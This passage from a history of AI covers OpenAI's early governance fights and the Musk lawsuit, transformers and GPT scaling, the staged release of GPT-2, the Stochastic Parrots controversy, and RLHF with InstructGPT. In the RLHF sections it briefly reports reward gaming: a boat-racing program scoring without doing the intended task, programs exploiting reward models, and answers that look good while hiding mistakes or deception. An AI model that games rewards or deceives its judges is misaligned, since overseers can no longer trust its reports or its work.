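Musk wanted to own 50% to 60% of the new company. On 13 September 2017 he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each. The board would then grow to 12 or 16 members, leaving Musk with about a quarter of the votes. Musk gave the jury the same account of his intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

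Musk's proposal also required all but one of the existing directors to agree before anyone could join or leave the board, so two directors loyal to him could have blocked every new member. He would have lost control, as promised, only if he continued to allow it.

Sutskever and Brockman objected a week later. They said they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up their shares and their own control. But they said his plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and OpenAI existed partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from raising this sooner. In the same email they told Altman they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed.

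Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told them to either start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

In court, Altman said he had not believed that Musk's control would be temporary, according to The Mendocino Voice. He also testified that Musk wanted his children to inherit control, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so. The email from Sutskever and Brockman is better evidence of the general danger, because they wrote it while they still hoped to keep Musk.

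In 2017 Brockman wrote in his private diary that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and turn it into a company without him. He explained to the court that such a step would have served the mission but would have made it hard to look at himself in the mirror, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*.

### Musk leaves

The nonprofit still needed money, so in January 2018 the founders considered selling a new digital currency to the public. Members of the safety team had many concerns, and Musk refused to support the idea because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

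Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk that month that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not raise enough to compete with Google. He also gave a new reason to doubt the policy of openness, which was that Google could copy any published idea almost at once and use it on a larger scale. A laboratory that published but could not compete might therefore be helping Google for free. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using the profits from self-driving cars to pay for AI. Musk agreed that nothing else had a chance. Brockman preferred to expand OpenAI and try to keep it a nonprofit. He wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and argued that OpenAI's moral high ground was its biggest asset.

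Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. OpenAI said publicly that Tesla's growing work on AI could create a conflict of interest, which was true but left out the arguments over money and control. That December, he gave OpenAI a "0%. Not 1%" chance of being relevant next to Google unless it changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. He was right about the cost, but did not foresee that another large company would pay it.

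### The charter and the capped-profit company

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and states that OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity. It also makes the unusual promise that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The clause addressed the danger of a race, but it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival met the conditions. Six weeks after leaving the board, Musk saw a draft and replied "Sounds fine".

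The charter's commitment to staying at the cutting edge of AI had more practical effect. OpenAI argued that safety research and policy work alone would not give it enough influence. A nonprofit that only studied safety or criticised other laboratories' work could have run on donations, but building the most capable systems required larger computers, and OpenAI needed investors to pay for them. In March 2019 it created a company that could offer those investors a return.

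The new company, OpenAI LP, capped what each investor could earn, at 100 times the investment for the first round. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any return above that would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable, which was the case the founders had in mind. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it.

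Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement on 6 March and said that he was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment. Five days later, Musk asked only that Altman make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. According to Altman, OpenAI had offered Musk shares and he had declined them.

### Microsoft and the 2025 restructuring

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. A month earlier, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had warned his superiors that the company was several years behind Google in the scale of its machine learning. OpenAI would run its work on Microsoft's cloud, so much of the money came back as payment for computing. By 2023, when OpenAI's language models were attracting huge public interest, Microsoft had promised about $13 billion in all.

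Large investors disliked the caps on their returns and the power of a board that had no duty to them, especially after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

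The restructuring of October 2025 removed the caps and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. Later investments reduced these stakes to 22.5% and 23.3%.

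Whether this was a good deal for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports a valuation of $852 billion, at which the nonprofit's 22.5% would be worth about $190 billion, well over a thousand times what the donors gave. Under the old caps, the nonprofit might have waited many years for any profits. But if OpenAI built the AGI described in its charter, the nonprofit would get less than a quarter of the value under the new arrangement, instead of almost everything above the caps.

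### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. He originally made 26 claims. Four against OpenAI and its leaders were still set for trial in April 2026, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). Musk then dropped the fraud claims. The two that remained were that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

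OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had attached no restrictions to his donations and had taken part in planning a for-profit subsidiary. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever, who left the company in 2024, also testified that Musk had never negotiated any special promises. The emails strongly support the claim that Musk took part in planning, since he suggested an ordinary company in 2015 and asked for most of the shares in 2017.

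They don't fully refute his complaint. Musk testified that he had accepted a for-profit arm but not one that overshadowed the nonprofit, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Brockman's shares were worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial. In September 2017, Musk had also made further funding depend on a commitment from the others, and his adviser Shivon Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue as a nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee it. It is unclear what they guaranteed. In his email, Musk asked them to commit to staying, and Zilis described a guarantee that they wouldn't "go off doing something else", which might have meant only that they would not leave to found a company.

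On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The jurors had answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had made a binding charitable promise or broken one.

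*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the time limit was three years. Musk had seen the capped-profit plan more than five years before he filed the federal case. However, in October 2022 he texted Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch". This supports his case because it suggests that the scale of the business had only recently begun to trouble him.

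Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

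## Scaling up language models, from the transformer to GPT-3

OpenAI's founders decided in 2017 that they needed far more computing power, and their best evidence came from a video game. Over the next three years, the company's researchers applied the same approach to language, using a network design from Google. They expected a model that predicts the next word to keep improving, and to gain new abilities, if they made it larger and trained it on more text. Each attempt cost much more than the last, and nobody could be sure that the next one would bring further gains.

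### The transformer

The best translation systems of 2016 were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it as a list of numbers. After each word, it calculates a new summary from the old one and the new word. It therefore can't calculate the hundredth summary until it has finished the ninety-ninth, however many chips are available. Different chips could work on different sentences, but with long texts they soon ran out of memory. Information from an early word could also affect a later one only if it survived every step in between.

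Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, got rid of the running summary. Their design, the transformer, relies on attention, a way for each token to take information directly from other tokens. Earlier systems had mostly used attention as an addition to a recurrent network. It works in five steps:

1. Each token starts as a list of numbers, as in the Montreal group's 2003 model. Learned weights turn this list into three others, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at this position, the key describes what kind of information a token has, and the value is the information itself.
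2. The program compares a token's query with each key by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. This gives a score.
3. It divides each score by the square root of the length of the lists. Without this step, long lists would produce such large scores that training would slow down.
4. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
5. The output is the average of the values, using those weights.

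Suppose the text so far is "the ship left" and the network is processing "left", whose query is (2, 0). The numbers in this example are invented, and real lists are much longer.

| Token | Key | Score | Score / √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | (0, 1) |
| ship | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.58 | (4, 0) |
| left | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.28 | (1, 2) |

The output for "left" is 0.14 × (0, 1) + 0.58 × (4, 0) + 0.28 × (1, 2), or about (2.6, 0.7). Most of it comes from "ship", so the network now has information about what left, which makes "port" a better guess than "work".

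In a language model, the calculation for each token uses only that token and the ones before it, because otherwise the network could copy the next token instead of predicting it. Within a layer, the calculation for one token does not need the result for another, so chips can do both at once. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore gives 1,000 predictions in a single pass during training, but when generating new text, the model still produces one token at a time.

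A full transformer does this with several sets of queries, keys and values side by side in each layer, and stacks many layers. It also adds numbers that mark each token's position, since attention on its own ignores word order. The main drawback is that doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

The larger of the two versions of the transformer took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs. Its English-to-French translations scored 41.8 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The previous best system, a combination of several networks, scored 41.3 and took about 50 times as much computation to train.

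The paper does not explain why Google made the design public, but the company probably saw little reason to keep it secret. Its researchers published routinely, and the freedom to publish helped Google recruit, just as Sutskever had said openness helped OpenAI. The paper also presented the transformer mainly as a better and faster way to translate. Karpathy later worried that Google would copy OpenAI's ideas, but OpenAI copied the transformer from Google.

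### GPT-1 and GPT-2

In June 2018 Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI trained a transformer of about 100 million parameters on some 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it a little further on labelled examples of each task, such as answering questions about a passage. This model, now known as GPT-1, beat the previous best results on nine of 12 tasks, although many of the competing models had been designed for a single task. Google followed that October with BERT, a 340-million-parameter model trained to fill in missing words, and later used it in its search engine.

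OpenAI described its next model, GPT-2, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To filter out low-quality pages, the researchers used only those linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes.

This time OpenAI skipped the extra training on labelled examples and relied on the translations, summaries and answered questions that web pages already contain. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 was right 63% of the time, compared with 59% for the previous best system and over 95% for people. It did much worse on a test based on Google searches, where it answered only 4% of the questions correctly, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI expected more data and computing power to help, but had not yet measured how much.

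### Measuring the benefit of size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, provided one. At OpenAI they trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the loss of each on text it had not seen. If there was plenty of training text, the results fitted a simple formula:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / number of parameters)^0.076

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a fall of 16%. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 for one with 15 billion. Jelinek's perplexity falls from about ten to about seven. To halve the loss, a developer would need about 9,000 times as many parameters.

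These returns were modest but predictable. The loss also fell smoothly with more data and more compute, and the trend for compute held over a more than millionfold increase. Networks of the same size usually had losses within a few per cent of each other, whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide. So a laboratory could train some small models cheaply, draw a line through the results and estimate how well a very expensive model would perform. Kaplan and his colleagues accepted that the line would have to flatten eventually, but saw no sign of it.

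Nobody knew why the exponents had these values. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presented the first theory that predicts one of them for real text, though only when data is the limit. The theory uses two measurable properties of language: how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and how much each extra token of context helps to predict the next. In 2020 the formula was only a pattern in some experiments, and it might not have held for a larger model.

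### GPT-3

OpenAI tested the pattern with GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the tokens came from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, which the researchers filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from web pages linked from Reddit, books and Wikipedia.

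Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that each parameter needs when the network processes a token, and the other four come from the backward pass. The total is about 14,000 times what the larger translation model of 2017 needed. OpenAI used Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster built by Microsoft, its new investor. A single V100 running at a third of its top speed would have needed roughly 250 years. Training on this scale was possible only because the transformer lets thousands of chips work on the same model.

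GPT-3's loss was almost exactly on the trend line. An ability that Brown and his colleagues called few-shot learning attracted more attention. A user types a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, then a new English word, and the model continues the pattern. Its parameters don't change, so it can do many jobs without further training. Given a few examples, GPT-3 correctly answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test, more than any earlier system, including some that had trained on that test's practice questions or could look up documents.

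The arithmetic results suggested that increasing a model's size could produce new abilities quite suddenly. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right only about half the time, while the full model got every two-digit addition right. The full model's accuracy fell to 80% with three digits, about a quarter with four and a tenth with five. It was not simply looking up most of its answers, because the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found just 17, and some of its errors came from failing to carry a 1.

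GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never spell a word backwards. The published scores were also flawed because a bug had left some test questions in the training text, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and his colleagues checked the affected tests and thought the bug had hardly changed most scores.

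### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan's group had also advised developers with ten times as much compute to make their model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the industry followed this advice. By 2021 Nvidia and Microsoft had trained a 530-billion-parameter model on slightly less text than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

Making models larger without training them on much more text turned out to be wasteful. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind. In one experiment they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each, with smaller models getting more text. Mid-sized models did best, because very small ones had too few parameters and very large ones were trained on too little text. As the budget grew, the ideal numbers of parameters and tokens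 grew at about the same rate. With ten times as much compute, the model should therefore be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

They summed this up in a formula with three parts:

loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove. The second part is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. Once the second part is small, making the model bigger gains almost nothing, and the third part stays the same.

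DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's group used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on a large collection of exam questions, over seven points higher than Gopher.

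The 2020 advice was wrong partly because of how the study set the step size, which is normally reduced during training. Kaplan's group used the same schedule of reductions for every model, regardless of the amount of text. If training stops halfway through a schedule meant for a longer run, the steps are still too big and the loss is higher than it should be. This distorted the comparison between adding text and adding parameters. Most of the models in the study were also very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

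*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. By that rule, OpenAI should have used the same compute to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

Developers kept scaling up models after the correction, but good text became as important as chips, and a laboratory could get a model that was both better and cheaper to run. Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of serving users. With millions of users, the savings from running a smaller model soon exceed the cost of its extra training.

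### Why OpenAI made the bet first

A month after the GPT-2 announcement, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning who also worked for DeepMind, published a short essay that many researchers took as a case for scaling. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research. Researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which was satisfying and helped for a while. But in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, these programs later lost to general methods, mainly search and learning, that could use much more computation. The lesson was bitter because it made much of the researchers' cleverness irrelevant.

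IBM's speech recognition group and AlexNet fit this account well, but the transformer fits less well because it was itself a clever design. Bender, Gebru and colleagues note in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that adding parameters to the leading kind of recurrent network had brought no noticeable improvement. Cheap computation helped language models only after somebody had found a network that could use it. Sutton also wanted machines that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but GPT-3 learned from an enormous record of what people had already discovered.

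DeepMind had an early supporter of scaling on its staff, and Google had invented the transformer. Google also had far more chips than OpenAI, so a shortage of chips cannot explain why OpenAI was first to scale up language models.

DeepMind's reasons were partly a matter of taste. According to Mallaby, Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering, whereas Sutskever liked that OpenAI respected its engineers. DeepMind's greatest successes, the Atari player and AlphaGo, had learned by acting and receiving rewards, which also matched Legg's definition of intelligence. A program that only predicted text must therefore have looked like a detour to DeepMind's researchers.

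Google built large language models but spread its effort over many designs. By early 2021 it had one with 1.6 trillion parameters, which used only a small part of its network for each token. Google also had a very profitable search engine that BERT could improve immediately. A program that wrote fluent but unreliable paragraphs had no obvious place in that business, whereas OpenAI had no older product to protect.

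OpenAI's decision therefore mattered, but probably for a year or two at most, because other companies were also building larger models. Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, Google had one with 11 billion, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. Somebody would have reached 175 billion before long. OpenAI went straight to that size because it trusted the measured trend that larger models performed better.

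### The case against scaling

In 2020, some language researchers thought the gains from making models larger were already running out. They pointed to a test of guessing a passage's last word, where doubling the size of the best model had raised the score by only 1.5%. They argued that adding more hardware and data was "not the path forward". Within months, GPT-3 raised the record on that test from 68% to 76%, and to 86% when given some examples first.

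Another objection, which has held up better, is that the scaling law predicts the average loss over all tokens, while people care about particular tasks. Nobody could have told from Kaplan's curves, for example, at what size a model would learn to add. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that performance on some tasks improves steadily with scale, while on others it levels off or gets worse. They trained a separate neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks from a model's earlier results, and its average error was two percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. Task performance can therefore be forecast, but not from the loss alone.

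A third group expected the approach to become too expensive, because each 16% fall in the loss takes ten times as many parameters. They were right about the expense, and OpenAI later relied on training after pretraining, which suggests that increasing size alone was no longer worth the money. But investors kept paying, and pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, which is evidence that pretraining had not reached its limit.

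### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the full model at first because it worried about misuse. Its announcement warned that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate the production of abusive or fake posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion.

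Many researchers found this ridiculous. A single machine learning group could reproduce the work, and the samples were impressive but full of mistakes. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Yann LeCun joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Others suspected a publicity stunt, or complained that a company with "Open" in its name was keeping its work secret.

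OpenAI released versions of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports what OpenAI learned in those nine months. Its staff watched forums known for spreading disinformation and organising hate groups. They found some talk of using GPT-2, mostly after the first news stories, but those involved had little technical skill and apparently built nothing. Governments and well-organised criminals would have been much harder to spot, and Solaiman and her colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with such models.

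Researchers at Cornell University gave GPT-2 the start of a real New York Times story, let it write the rest and picked the most readable results. About 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible. For the two larger versions, the figure was around 75%, about the same as for the real articles. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. A group at the Middlebury Institute in California trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing, and it soon produced text that fitted each ideology.

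OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing with about 95% accuracy. It is less useful in practice because false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If one article in 100 comes from the model and the detector makes mistakes equally often in both directions, then out of 10,000 articles it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495 written by people.

Students at Brown University published a similar model before the nine-month delay was over, partly to show that it was possible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The lack of misuse is also hard to draw conclusions from, since OpenAI had withheld the full version. But the delay had few drawbacks, and it led to the first serious evidence on how such models might deceive people.

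The fear was more premature than wrong. When Brown's group tested GPT-3 a year later, people could tell its short news articles from real ones only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. OpenAI never published GPT-3's parameters. Instead, from June 2020, it let customers use the model on OpenAI's own computers, which allowed it to cut off anyone who abused the model and to charge for access.

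*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some people still recommend releasing models in stages, and gives an example of how this can fail. In 2022, Stability AI offered access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the parameters, and somebody leaked them 12 days later.

### Stochastic parrots

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, thought language models could do harm even when used as intended. Their paper is about the effects of companies building ever larger ones.

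"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the expense and environmental damage of large language models. It cited an estimate that one search for a better transformer design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. Only rich organisations could afford such work, and it mostly benefited people who spoke well-supported languages, while climate change would hurt other people first. The paper questioned whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building similar ones for their own language, Dhivehi.

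They also argued that a huge amount of text is not necessarily representative. GPT-2's pages came from links on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI had trained its filter to prefer pages like GPT-2's. Another widely used collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them to do with sex, a rule that would also exclude many harmless pages by gay and transgender people. A model trained on such text learns its prejudices and keeps them even after society's views change.

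Bender and Gebru wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document properly, which would have ruled out GPT-3. Their point was that nobody at OpenAI could know what was in the model's training text, which would take about 1,600 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

The title refers to their last argument. They called a language model a stochastic parrot because it strings words together according to how often they co-occur, with no reference to what they mean. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. People automatically imagine a mind behind fluent text, as Weizenbaum's secretary had with ELIZA, and may then trust a statement that nobody meant or checked. The paper adds that researchers had misled themselves in the same way, by treating high scores on language tests as progress towards understanding, and so had neglected other approaches.

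### Gebru's exit from Google

Google asked Gebru to retract the paper before it appeared. On 2 December 2020 she announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had set conditions for staying that Google could not meet, and that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru replied, in a message quoted by Information Age, "I hadn't resigned". She said she had asked for simple conditions and promised to respond after her holiday.

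According to Data Center Dynamics, Gebru had told Google that she would not retract the paper without further discussion, and that if there was none, she would leave after an appropriate time. Google cut off her access at once. Offering to leave later if talks fail is different from resigning immediately, so her account seems closer to the truth than Google's. The paper may not have been the only reason. Fortune (2020) reports that her managers also objected to a message she had sent to a staff email list accusing Google of paying lip service to diversity. They called it inconsistent with a manager's duties.

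Dean also said that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He complained that Gebru had shared it only a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks (AI News, 2021). MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of that work, though the draft argued that such efforts were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". If so, Google treated a paper that criticised an important part of its business more strictly than most.

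More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the way she had left, but The Next Web (2020) reports that critics called the apology "half-baked". In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. The paper came out the following month, with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as one of its four named authors.

The episode made the paper far more famous, but Google went on building large language models. Bender feared that the episode would discourage critical research inside companies, where many of the field's ethics specialists worked.

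### How the paper's claims have fared

The warnings about trusting fluent text and about undocumented data have held up best. Developers now disclose less about their training text than OpenAI did for GPT-3. The claim about bias was well supported when Bender and Gebru made it, because other researchers had already shown that GPT-3 could answer harmless prompts with abuse. Later training on people's preferences has made openly abusive answers much rarer, but it cannot show what else a model has learned.

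David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, calculated in 2021 that the 284-tonne emissions estimate was about 88 times too high, because the search had used a much smaller network than outsiders assumed. But they put emissions from training GPT-3 at about 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so the worry about emissions was reasonable even though its best-known example was wrong. The prediction that only rich organisations could compete has largely come true.

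The claim that "no actual language understanding is taking place" has held up worst, at least as a guide to what the models would be able to do. It rested partly on experiments in which models of BERT's generation failed once researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions, which was good evidence about those models. It also rested on a theoretical argument that text contains only the form of language, so nobody can learn meaning from it alone. But predicting text often requires knowledge of what it describes, and GPT-3 had already learned to add numbers it had probably never seen together. Bender and Gebru could reply that adding correctly is not understanding, and that later systems have also learned from images and from checking their own programs. These points defend the philosophical claim, but they give little support to the suggestion that larger language models might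 lead research "down the garden path".

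## ChatGPT and the public warnings that followed it

GPT-3 could respond to an instruction by adding more instructions instead of following it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, usually did what people asked. The change came largely from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that researchers worried about AI safety had helped to develop. ChatGPT's success brought old fears about superintelligence to a much larger public. Within a year, the British prime minister had held a summit on those fears, and OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive.

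### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a score, which games supply but most useful tasks don't. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer can invent a simple scoring rule, but the robot may earn a high score without doing what anyone wanted, as OpenAI's boat-racing program had. The group, which included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, linked this problem to Bostrom's worry about machines with badly chosen goals.

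They let people judge the behaviour instead. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one or two seconds, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give clips scores that predicted these choices:

probability that a person prefers clip 1 = e^(score 1) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way.

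The program then learned to earn high scores from the reward model, so people had to judge less than 1% of what it did. After about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot could do backflips, for which nobody had a good scoring formula. The contractors had to keep judging new clips throughout training, because otherwise the program could exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

### InstructGPT

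OpenAI later used the same idea to improve GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to customers' requests and to some they had made up themselves. GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 such examples, learning to predict the answers token by token.
2. For about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to learn from, and ranking nine gives 36. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict which answer in each pair the contractor preferred.
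3. The language model answered about 31,000 requests and the reward model scored its answers. Proximal policy optimisation, the method OpenAI had used for Dota 2, then made high-scoring answers more likely.

The loss in the second step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the contractor's choice. If the model scores two answers 1.5 and 0.5, it assigns the first a probability of 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the contractor chose the first answer and 1.31 if the contractor chose the second, and training changes the scores more in the second case.

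A model that only pursued high scores might drift into strange text that the reward model happened to overrate. The third step therefore includes a penalty:

reward = score − β × ln(new probability of the answer / its probability after step 1)

If β is 0.1 and an answer has become eight times as likely as it was after the first step, the penalty is about 0.21. OpenAI also mixed in some pretraining text, because without it the model got worse at tasks such as translation.

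People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Its final training runs used less than 2% of the compute needed to train GPT-3. The comparison partly favoured InstructGPT, because many of the test requests came from people already using an early version of it. But the results were similar for requests written for GPT-3, and for judges who had taken no part in the training.

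People's preference for the small model's answers did not mean it was more capable. It was better at working out what they wanted, but training on tens of thousands of examples could not give it the large model's knowledge. InstructGPT still made things up, though about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that required using only the information supplied. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false premise and offered several theories. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more abusive text than GPT-3 did.

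The model learned the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions and agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone the models would affect.

### Did safety research speed up AI?

The commercial value of RLHF was obvious early on. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a reaction to the InstructGPT paper, recommended it even to people who cared only about capabilities. After ChatGPT succeeded, some people concerned about AI risk thought the research had done more harm than good.

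Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed a basic solution before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise a machine whose work people cannot judge. He also believed companies would have adopted RLHF or something similar without him. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on well-written conversations alone would have worked nearly as well.

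Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he blamed it for starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He and Christiano later roughly estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive because ChatGPT was released. Christiano thought one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to 16.

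In OpenAI's own tests, contractors preferred models trained in all three steps to models that had only copied good answers, so the human feedback mattered. But OpenAI had been selling access to InstructGPT since January 2022, and it had attracted far less attention than ChatGPT did, which suggests that the free chat website mattered more.

RLHF also has a weakness as a safety method, because it rewards answers that look good to the person judging them, who may miss a mistake or a deception. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* notes that researchers had been pointing out such problems for years, and recommends that companies disclose more about how they use the method so that others can check for risks.

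### The release of ChatGPT

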